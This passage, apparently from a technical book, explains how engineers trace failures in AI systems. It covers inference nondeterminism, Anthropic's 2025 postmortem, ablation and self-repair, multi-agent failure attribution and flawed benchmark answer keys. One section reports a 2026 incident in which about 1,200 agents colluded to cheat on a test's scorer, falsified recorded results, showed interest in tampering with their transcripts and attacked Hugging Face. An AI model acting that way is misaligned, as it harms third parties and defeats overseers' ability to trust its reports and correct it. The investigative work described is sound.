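A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab (a different company from the maker of the Connection Machine) sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and further differences followed.

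The underlying cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 100 from the first pair and 0.8 from the second, then rounds their sum, 100.8, up to 101.

Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a graphics processor (GPU) with two processing units. If there is only one row of four numbers to add, each unit adds a pair. If there are four rows, each unit adds whole rows, because that keeps both units busy without splitting any row. With the numbers above, the same request would get 101 on a quiet server and 100 on a busy one. Real differences are much smaller, but when two tokens are almost equally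 probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later token depends on that one.

A language model can give different answers to the same request because the request is processed in a batch with other users' requests, which the user can't control. An identical batch gives identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the variation isn't caused by the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which many people had blamed. It ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

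The lab's remedy is to split every sum the same way, whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It also makes the model slower, because no single way of splitting suits both small and large batches. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, and Zhao and colleagues have also measured this slowdown.

| Measurement | Ordinary method | Same splitting for every batch |
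|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: time for 1,000 short answers | 26 seconds | 55 seconds, or 42 after some improvement |
| Gond and colleagues: output for 11 requests at once | 931 tokens a second | 415 tokens a second |
| Zhao and colleagues: time for one step with 32 requests | 19.4 milliseconds | 88.4 milliseconds |

In Gond and colleagues' test, only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but all 11 slowed down. Their alternative generates tokens by the ordinary fast method, then recalculates them in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs, the program goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of requests never have to go back, and requests that don't need to be repeatable skip the check. Zhao and colleagues instead process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size with dummy requests, which reduces the 88.4 milliseconds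 to 32.6.

None of these methods guarantees the same answer on different hardware or a different software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of GPUs could alter answers considerably, especially for models that reason at length. Some models also send each token to only a few of their parts, called experts, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that other people's requests can affect which experts handle a token. An engineer who wants to reproduce a failure should therefore record the hardware, software version and batch size as well as the prompt.

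### Reducing the input

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer at the end of a conversation of 64 messages. An engineer can look for the cause by testing half of the messages at a time, keeping whichever half still produces the failure, and halving it again. If a single message causes the failure, six halvings are enough to find it. If the failure depends on two messages in different halves, neither half produces it alone, so the engineer has to remove smaller pieces. When failures occur by chance, the engineer also has to run the model several times after each cut.

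Compensation can also mislead the engineer here. In the earlier example, a defective module always favoured the riverside sense of "bank", and the system went wrong on a story about an angler who stopped to cash a cheque. The failure disappears if the engineer removes the fishing, because the topic module then assigns high confidence to money and outweighs the defective module. It also disappears if the engineer removes the cheque, because the riverside sense is then a reasonable reading. The defective module hasn't changed in either case. The shortest failing input must therefore include both details, which suggests that the system fails when the topic is uncertain.

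### Separating the network from the software around it

The obvious test is to run the same connection strengths on different hardware or software and compare the token probabilities. If the probabilities differ by more than rounding can explain, something outside the network is probably wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how diagnosis took weeks because three such faults overlapped.

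In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) of a million tokens. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers misdirected many more, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misdirected. Follow-up messages usually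 went to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English might include a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

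The history of the third fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround. The cause was that some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens as the most probable. In late August 2025, the engineers rewrote this code to remove the mismatch. They believed this fixed the cause, so they also removed the workaround.

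But the workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the software found the most probable tokens with an approximate method, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code worked correctly on an ordinary processor. On TPUs, the fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4. It reversed the change for all three models and switched to an exact method, which by then was only slightly slower. An engineer who kept the batch size constant to make failures reproducible could easily have chosen a size at which this fault never appeared.

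Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety evaluations, manual tests and initial releases to small groups of users had missed all three faults. The evaluations failed partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model can write one wrong token, notice it and still reach the right answer, and a benchmark that marks only the final answer counts this as a success. The evaluations were also noisy. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change to the servers.

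The routing fault would have been hard to detect even with a very large test, because it affected such a small share of requests. Suppose a correct server gets 80% of test questions right and a wrong one gets 70%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the average falls by 0.08 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a tester would need about four million questions before the change and as many after it. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take about 290 questions on each. As with the voting modules, the tester has to test where the fault can affect the result.

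Anthropic has since said that it will run evaluations continuously on the servers that users reach, and that it has built tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traced complaints about another decline to three separate changes. In March, the company had reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Later that month, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug kept deleting it at every turn, so Claude lost track of why it was doing what it was doing. In April, an added instruction to keep answers short made Claude worse at programming.

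At first, neither the company's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers discovered the damage the instruction caused by removing lines from the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

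### Faults in the training program

The software that trains a network can also be faulty, and its faults then affect every copy of the network. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, report that only a small share of the bugs in such programs cause crashes. Most are logic or configuration mistakes that let the program finish but produce a worse network than it should.

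A test score isn't enough to tell whether the training program has a bug. All networks make some mistakes, so a wrong answer doesn't prove there is one, and nobody knows beforehand what score a correct program would have reached. Training also adjusts every connection to reduce the error, so the rest of the network can learn to make up for a part that isn't learning.

Ben Braiek and Khomh therefore check the training itself. Before, during and after training, their tool, TheDeepChecker, looks for violations of properties that correct training should have. One such property is that the connections start with small random values. If 100 units in a layer start with identical incoming and outgoing connections, they receive identical corrections and stay identical, so the layer can do no more than a single unit could. A program can detect this before training starts, whereas a tester would see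 only a poor score at the end.

The team tested the tool on programs with planted faults and on 20 faulty programs that people had posted on a help forum or repaired in public projects. It covered more kinds of bug than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger and was more accurate at detecting unstable learning. But it was built for comparatively simple networks, and a clean result rules out only the faults in its catalogue.

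### Ablation and activation patching

If the software is sound, the engineer has to look inside the network. One way to do this is ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the network and seeing what changes. The engineer can set the part's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on an unrelated input.

In the voting example, ablation points to the wrong module. Removing the broken module leaves two sound ones, and if a coin toss settles their disagreements, the system is right on 95.0% of questions, the same as before. Removing a sound module instead reduces accuracy to 72.5%. Ablation correctly shows which modules the system depends on, but an engineer who chose the module with the largest effect would start repairing a sound one.

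Activation patching replaces a part's activity with the activity it had during a different run. For example, a model might answer one customer's message correctly and fail on another that differs by a single word. The engineer runs the model on the first message and records every layer's activity. Then the engineer runs it on the second message, replaces one layer's activity with the recorded values and lets the later layers continue from there. If the answer becomes correct, that layer carries information that makes the difference between success and failure. Repeating this with smaller parts narrows the search.

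For the voting modules, the equivalent is to replace each module's answers with those of a working version. Replacing the broken module's answers brings accuracy back to 99.3%, while replacing a working module's answers changes nothing. But the engineer needs a version that works, such as the model before an update, or a similar input on which the model succeeds. Patching from another input also shows only what matters to the difference between the two inputs, so it will miss a part that is defective in the same way on both.

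### Self-repair in language models

Ablation studies of language models have repeatedly found that later parts change their behaviour when an earlier part is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a model with seven billion parameters factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the most probable token, excluding its influence on later layers. The total effect is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer.

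The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and except in the late layers the two measures were hardly related. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18 (attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens), and layer 20 then contributed much more. Some other layers had been lowering the score of the most probable token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Some training methods switch off parts of a network at random, which would teach it to cope with losses, but this model was not trained that way.

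In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended this to individual attention heads, which make up an attention layer, and to a broad range of text. They found self-repair in several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied from head to head.

Parts can compensate for one another without a spare part taking over when another fails. Suppose an early part adds 10 points to the correct answer's score, and a later part subtracts 0.4 points for each point the early part adds. Together they contribute 6 points. If an engineer ablates the early part, the later part has nothing to respond to and subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 6 points instead of 10. The later part appears to have made up the other 4 points, but it has only stopped subtracting them.

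Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such counterweights explain self-repair. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two units carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The team varied the strength *λ* of this signal rather than just removing it, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement). They then measured how much each of 81 later parts contributed to the correct verdict.

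A spare part that waits for a failure should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, then switch on. A counterweight should respond in proportion all the way:

contribution = *own* + *γ* × *λ*,

where *own* is what the part contributes when the signal is neutral, and *γ* is how strongly it responds to the signal. If *γ* is negative, the part is a counterweight, and if it is positive, the part passes the signal on. Of the 81 parts, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them as counterweights. The team fitted the lines at three strengths and checked them at two others in between, where they were typically off by 9% of the part's range of response. The size of *γ* was also related to how closely the connections of the two parts matched, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so an engineer could draw up a list of likely counterweights before running any test.

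The evidence is strong for this task, but narrow. The team chose parts whose connections favoured words for truth or falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The straight line holds only for activity between −1 and 1, the range that occurs naturally. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads that the team could examine followed the same rule. Other networks may still contain true spares, as a system of three voting modules does.

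The same work shows that setting a part to zero can be a poor way to remove its signal. Suppose a unit's activity is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. The neutral value is 4, so zero is on the same side of neutral as a false statement, but four times as far away. On a true statement, setting the unit to zero reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong (*λ* = −4). On a false statement, it makes the correct signal four times as strong. An engineer who averaged the two results would be combining a harmful effect with a helpful one.

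A small drop in performance after an ablation is weak evidence that a part is unimportant, because other parts may compensate for its loss. A larger contribution from a later part does not prove that it has taken over the work. An engineer can check by measuring direct and total effects separately, by replacing the signal in measured steps, and by ablating suspected partners together. Ablating parts together soon takes a lot of computation, since a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

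### How hard the search can become

Cleverer methods than trying every group can help, but some questions about networks, such as whether a given unit ever affects the output, are hard for any known method. The network described earlier for 3-SAT counts how many conditions in a list an input fails to satisfy. If we restrict its inputs to zeros and ones and add a unit that switches on when the count is zero, that unit affects the output for some input only if the list has a solution. A fast way to answer the question for every unit in every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

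Backups also make it hard to find the fewest parts whose loss would cause a failure, even for a single input. Suppose a network gives the right answer as long as one of its many backup routes survives, and each route runs through two parts. An engineer must then find the smallest set that includes at least one part from every route. This is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

These results concern the worst case, and an engineer can often answer an easier question instead. Suppose a network with a million parts answers correctly when intact and wrongly when every part is ablated. The engineer numbers the parts and ablates the first half. If the answer is still right, the engineer ablates more parts in the next test, and if it is wrong, the engineer ablates fewer, halving the remaining range each time. After about 20 steps, the engineer has found a part whose ablation changes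 the answer from right to wrong when all the parts before it are already ablated.

This procedure doesn't find the smallest set, and a different numbering may lead to a different part. Ablating half a network also pushes the rest far outside its normal activity, so the engineer has to confirm the result with a smaller intervention. But the procedure takes only 20 runs, and testing any proposed explanation on a particular input is just as practical. Unless 3-SAT has a fast solution, the hardness results rule out a general method that is always fast and always right.

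### Repairing the fault and testing again

Engineers can repair a fault in the surrounding software in the ordinary way. To repair a fault in the network itself, they usually have to train it further on examples of the failure. This can disturb what the network already does well, as learning about gibbons disturbed what had been learned about chimpanzees.

When parts compensate for one another, a correct repair can also make the system worse. Suppose one part wrongly adds 4 points to an answer's score, and during training another part has learned to subtract 4. If an engineer repairs only the first part, the score will be 4 points too low. The engineer may then mistake the repair for an error and undo it, leaving both faults in place. Something similar happened at Anthropic in August 2025, when correcting the precision of the calculation and removing the workaround exposed the fault in the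 approximate method.

The engineer should therefore test more than the original failure. New problems from the same region show whether the repair works beyond the examples used to make it, and problems from other regions show whether it has made performance worse there. The engineer should also test both the old and new versions with the suspected compensating parts ablated. If the repair has removed the fault, ablation should reduce the new version's performance less than the old version's. If more training has only strengthened the compensation, the fault will reappear when those parts are ablated.

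## Tracing failures in systems of many agents running at once

In some newer systems, the units that run in parallel are agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser and work on a task over many steps. An engineer has to work out what the numbers passed between parts of a neural network mean, but can read the messages agents send one another because they are in words. However, there may be far too many messages to read, and reading them may not reveal the cause of a failure.

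Suppose a company uses two agents to buy supplies. One looks up prices and is instructed to report them without tax. The other approves any order under $1,000, following instructions written for prices that include tax. The first agent reports a price of $950, the second approves it, and the company pays $1,140. Both agents followed their instructions, so testing them separately would reveal nothing wrong. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes more generally that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component of a system works as designed.

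The sequence of events matters too. If the first agent sends a correction a few seconds later, the second may have ignored it or may have approved the order before the correction arrived. An engineer can't tell which if the log records times only to the nearest minute.

### Kinds of failure

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published a classification of these failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first group concerns the system's design, as when an agent loses the history of a conversation or repeats a step. The second concerns misalignment between agents, as when a conversation restarts needlessly. The third concerns checking, as when no agent properly verifies the final answer.

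The annotators' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed 94% of the time. The team developed the categories while comparing annotators' labels, so the figure shows that people trained on the categories can apply them consistently, but not that the label identifies the cause. Cemri and colleagues also built a language-model judge to apply the labels. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that the collection contains 1,642 traces, or records of runs.

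The categories fit some systems better than others. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities together. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, which fits the second category. In another, later agents gave a confident answer without checking that earlier ones had found any real evidence, which fits the third. But a case in which the agents settled on a midpoint didn't fit any single category well.

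The agents that Cemri and colleagues studied shared a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that keep their own information private and act for different people. Some of the original failure categories, such as repeated steps, don't arise among these agents, and an act that is loyal to one person may be a failure from another's point of view.

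### Which agent, and at which step

To repair a system, an engineer needs to know where a particular run went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could locate the error. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. A program designed all of the systems except Magentic-One, which people designed.

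Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When a run contains several decisive errors, they blame the earliest. In the purchasing example, correcting either agent would have prevented the overspending, so they would blame the one that reported the price, only because it acted first.

The researchers tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time until it noticed a mistake. In the third, it repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table gives each method's average accuracy over both types of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

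| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best accuracy in finding the step with the error, 14.2%, is hardly better than guessing. Guessing does fairly well because the logs from program-designed systems have at most ten steps. Magentic-One's logs have up to 130, and on the longest ones all three methods almost never found the right step. But an engineer may only need to know roughly where to look, and on Magentic-One's logs, the model that read the whole log at once came within five steps of the error 43% of the time.

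The methods were more useful for finding patterns over many runs. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the agent most often responsible for failures, so an engineer would know which agent to improve first. However, a judge that always chose the busiest agent might produce a similar ranking without analyzing any of the failures.

People also find it hard to trace these failures. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 logs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, which they then discussed until they agreed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead keeps the different opinions, because annotators can reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure if they have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task.

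Other researchers have tried to improve on these methods. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) represents a run as a graph of causes rather than a list of steps. *StepFinder* (2026) trains on extra failures written by a language model, which also labels the faulty step in each one. This produces plenty of examples, but correcting a step other than the labeled one might also have prevented the failure.

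Scores from the newer tests can't safely be compared with Zhang and colleagues' 14.2%, which averages results with and without access to the correct answers. *BLADE* (2026) withholds those answers and uses a later benchmark, Who&When Pro. For one system in which agents debate, it also counts any turn by the right agent in the right round as the right step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces another benchmark and reports both exact matches and near misses, averaged over three runs. A fair comparison would run the old and new methods on the same logs, with the same information and the same rule for a correct step.

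### Replaying a run with one change

An engineer can directly test whether a message caused a failure by replaying the run with that message corrected. This requires restoring the files and each agent's memory to their state just before the message. Replacing a whole agent with one that works tests more generally whether that agent was at fault. Removing an agent may change nothing because another takes over its work, as can happen with ablation within a network.

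A single successful replay proves little, because the system might have succeeded the second time anyway. Suppose a failed run has 50 steps, and the system would succeed on 20% of replays from any of them. An engineer who replays it once from each step, making only changes that have no effect, can expect about ten successes. If the engineer then blames the earliest step with a success, that step has an 89% chance of being one of the first ten.

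The engineer therefore has to replay the original message several times as well. The effect of the message is

P(failure with the original message) − P(failure with the corrected message).

Distinguishing a 70% probability from a 40% probability takes about 40 replays of each version, as in AISI's comparison of two models on a simulated attack. Using the same random numbers in both versions doesn't remove the problem, because once one message changes, the agents read different text, and the same random numbers can lead them to choose different words.

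The engineer also has to decide whether to let the other agents respond to the change. Keeping their later messages fixed may leave them answering something that nobody said, while letting them respond may lead them to make new mistakes or correct old ones. Zhang and colleagues exclude new mistakes in their definition by assuming that the actions after the corrected step are also adjusted to be correct. In a real replay, agents can still make mistakes after that step, so the same correction can have a smaller effect.

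Some runs are impossible to replay. A website may have changed since the failure, or an agent may have sent an email that the engineer can't take back. The engineer may no longer have access to the model.

### Reading the record of about 1,200 agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the record. They had over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

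At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, mostly ones that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack. To see how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to the agents that wrote them. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

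OpenAI next supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of them. They took a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. Another six probably came from agents in the collection, though the record of the action was missing or unclear, and one had no identifiable author. This simpler search was also better for estimating how many agents had joined the attack, because a collection chosen for signs of the attack would contain mostly attackers.

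The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search them for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The model explained each example it found and rated the example's importance from 1 to 5. AI agents then analysed the highest-rated examples and some random ones, and the investigators read selected passages themselves. For some searches, they ran out of time to read much of the analysis.

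The results depended on how the investigators defined the behaviour they were searching for. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates using looser definitions were around 50%. One search for deception missed cases where agents had falsified the recorded results of their actions. A later search found such cases in at least 96 transcripts but missed some that the investigators already knew about, so the true number is probably higher. All the falsifications found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect.

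The transcripts didn't include the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had seen a clock. They checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to be close together, which made this test easier than estimating times in long stretches without a clock reading. The worst error was about nine hours, enough to place a message after the action it supposedly caused.

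The investigators could establish roughly how many agents took part and reconstruct the main sequence of events. They concluded that the attack grew out of joint efforts to cheat on the test, and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. This conclusion about motives is less certain than the number of agents, because GPT-5.6 Sol selected and summarised much of the evidence and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

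The investigators also could not test their explanation by replaying the incident, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved. Nobody could, for example, rerun the incident without the agent that started the message board to see whether the attack still happened. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and it and the investigators agreed on seven questions to examine. Those questions did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own report covers events before the attack and in the days after it.

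### Sampling messages that depend on one another

Before sampling a record like this, a tester has to decide what counts as one observation. The message board contained 1.2 million raw entries, but about 87% were fragments of roughly 6,000 files. In a random sample of 100 entries, about 87 would be pieces of files, and the largest files would appear most often. METR reassembled the fragments where it could and drew its samples of 100 from the other messages.

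A random sample of messages works for a question about the record itself, even though the messages depend on one another. METR wanted to know what share of messages came from agents in its collection, and every message had the same chance of selection. One of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent missing from the collection. If the other 99 authors were identified correctly, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from missing agents is 4.7%.

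Dependence between messages from the same agent matters when the tester wants to know how agents of this kind generally behave. An agent that is trying to cheat may send dozens of messages about it, but these are all evidence about one agent. The 70,000 messages from 1,200 agents average about 58 per agent. By the earlier formula for clustered errors, a similarity of 0.1 between one agent's messages would make the 70,000 equivalent to about 10,400 independent ones, and a similarity of 0.5 would make them equivalent to about 2,400. Both numbers would be lower if a few agents wrote a large share of the messages.

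It is therefore usually better to sample agents first and then a few messages from each. Suppose a reader needs an hour to understand an agent's run and another five minutes to judge each message, and the similarity is 0.1. In 100 hours, the reader could choose among these plans:

| Messages per agent | Agents | Messages read | Equivalent independent messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
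| 10 | 54 | 540 | 284 |
| 50 | 19 | 950 | 161 |

Sampling ten messages per agent is close to the best choice. To estimate the share of all messages that have some property, the reader has to give more weight to agents that wrote more. Otherwise, agents that wrote less will have too much influence on the estimate.

A random sample of agents may miss the most influential ones. If one of 1,200 agents coordinated much of the work, a sample of 60 would have only a 5% chance of including it. Investigators should also trace important events back through the messages that led to them, but should estimate how common a behaviour was from the random sample alone.

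Even the agents weren't independent of one another. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. If each had decided independently, the margin of error on 90% would be about 2.5 percentage points. But they read the same board, and one announcement could have influenced hundreds of them. For predicting what another group of agents would do, the incident is closer to one observation than to 533.

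To get more evidence about groups, testers need separate runs in which the groups can't communicate, preferably on different tasks. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 runs, in which nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times. A tester predicting how those models would do on new tasks would have 71 tasks to learn from, however many messages each run contained.

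## Checking that the test scores can be trusted

A sample of tasks gives a useful failure rate only if the scorer correctly identifies failed attempts and the system behaves in the test as it would in use. Adding more tasks reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer key or make an artificial test realistic.

### Faulty answer keys

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have widely used to compare language models. Each comes from a bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood at the time, and automatic tests check that its changes to the code solve the problem and break nothing else. Experts reviewed the problems in 2024 to remove faulty ones, with three people checking each.

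The reviewers who screened SWE-bench Verified missed many flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the description. For example, one set of tests requires a function to be named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct program that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't include. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

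The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set of 500 problems, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the set. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty tests could then have caused most of the remaining failures.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 tasks are broken. A first filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a team of engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. Some broken tasks raise scores because their tests check too little and let incomplete programs pass. The best score had reached 80.3%. If 70% of the tasks are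 sound, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

OpenAI's first audit could not have measured this second kind of error well, because it looked only at problems that a model often failed. To tell whether a score is too high or too low, an auditor has to check a random sample of passes as well as failures.

Answer keys for hard problems are especially difficult to check. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. After human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). That is 42% of the original 350. Scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to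 backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcement. The faulty key could therefore rank the models roughly, but it understated how many problems they could solve.

### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

A tester can correct an answer key one problem at a time. When a language model scores thousands of answers, the tester can instead measure how often the model makes mistakes and adjust the total score to account for them.

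Suppose the company with the four kinds of customer question uses a language model to score 10,000 answers. The true failure rate is 1.73%, so there are 173 failures and 9,827 sound answers. The scorer misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers, so it flags 156 real failures and 197 sound answers. The observed failure rate is therefore 3.53%, about twice the true rate.

Let *a* be the false-positive rate (the share of sound answers that the scorer flags) and *b* the false-negative rate (the share of failures that it misses). If *f* is the true failure rate, the observed rate is

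*o* = *f*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *f*)*a*,

and solving for *f* gives

*f* = (*o* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

Here that is (0.0353 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 1.7%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models that judge other models' answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that the uncorrected score can be too high or too low. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the score will be too high for a model that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for one that is right more often. A true gap of 10 percentage points between two models will also shrink to 6 in the scores.

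The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *a* and *b*, which come from answers that people have also judged. If people checked 200 sound answers and the scorer had flagged four of them, the estimate of *a* would be 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 5.0%. At 0.8%, the company's corrected failure rate would be 3.1%. At 5.0%, it would be below zero, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human labels of one kind for a film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates did fall below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), with 48 human-checked cases for each of two conditions, the corrected difference could be anywhere between −14.6 and +19.7 points.

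When failures are rare, correcting the total can take more human work than ignoring the scorer. For the corrected rate to be as precise as one from a simple random sample of 1,000 human judgements, people would have to check more than 1,400 sound answers just to estimate *a*. It is better to use the scorer to divide the answers into two groups, with people checking all 353 flagged answers and a random 647 of the rest to look for failures that the scorer missed. This also takes 1,000 judgements, but if the people are right, the standard error is about 0.2 points instead of 0.41.

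Comparing two models requires extra care because a scorer may judge one model's answers more accurately than the other's. The correction divides by 1 − *a* − *b*, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that guesses, so it magnifies any mistake when the scorer is poor. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured this denominator for Mistral Large scoring answers to biology questions. It was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B. In the biology comparisons, applying one model's error rates to both could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring the scorer's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to use the same rates for both.

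### Test conditions

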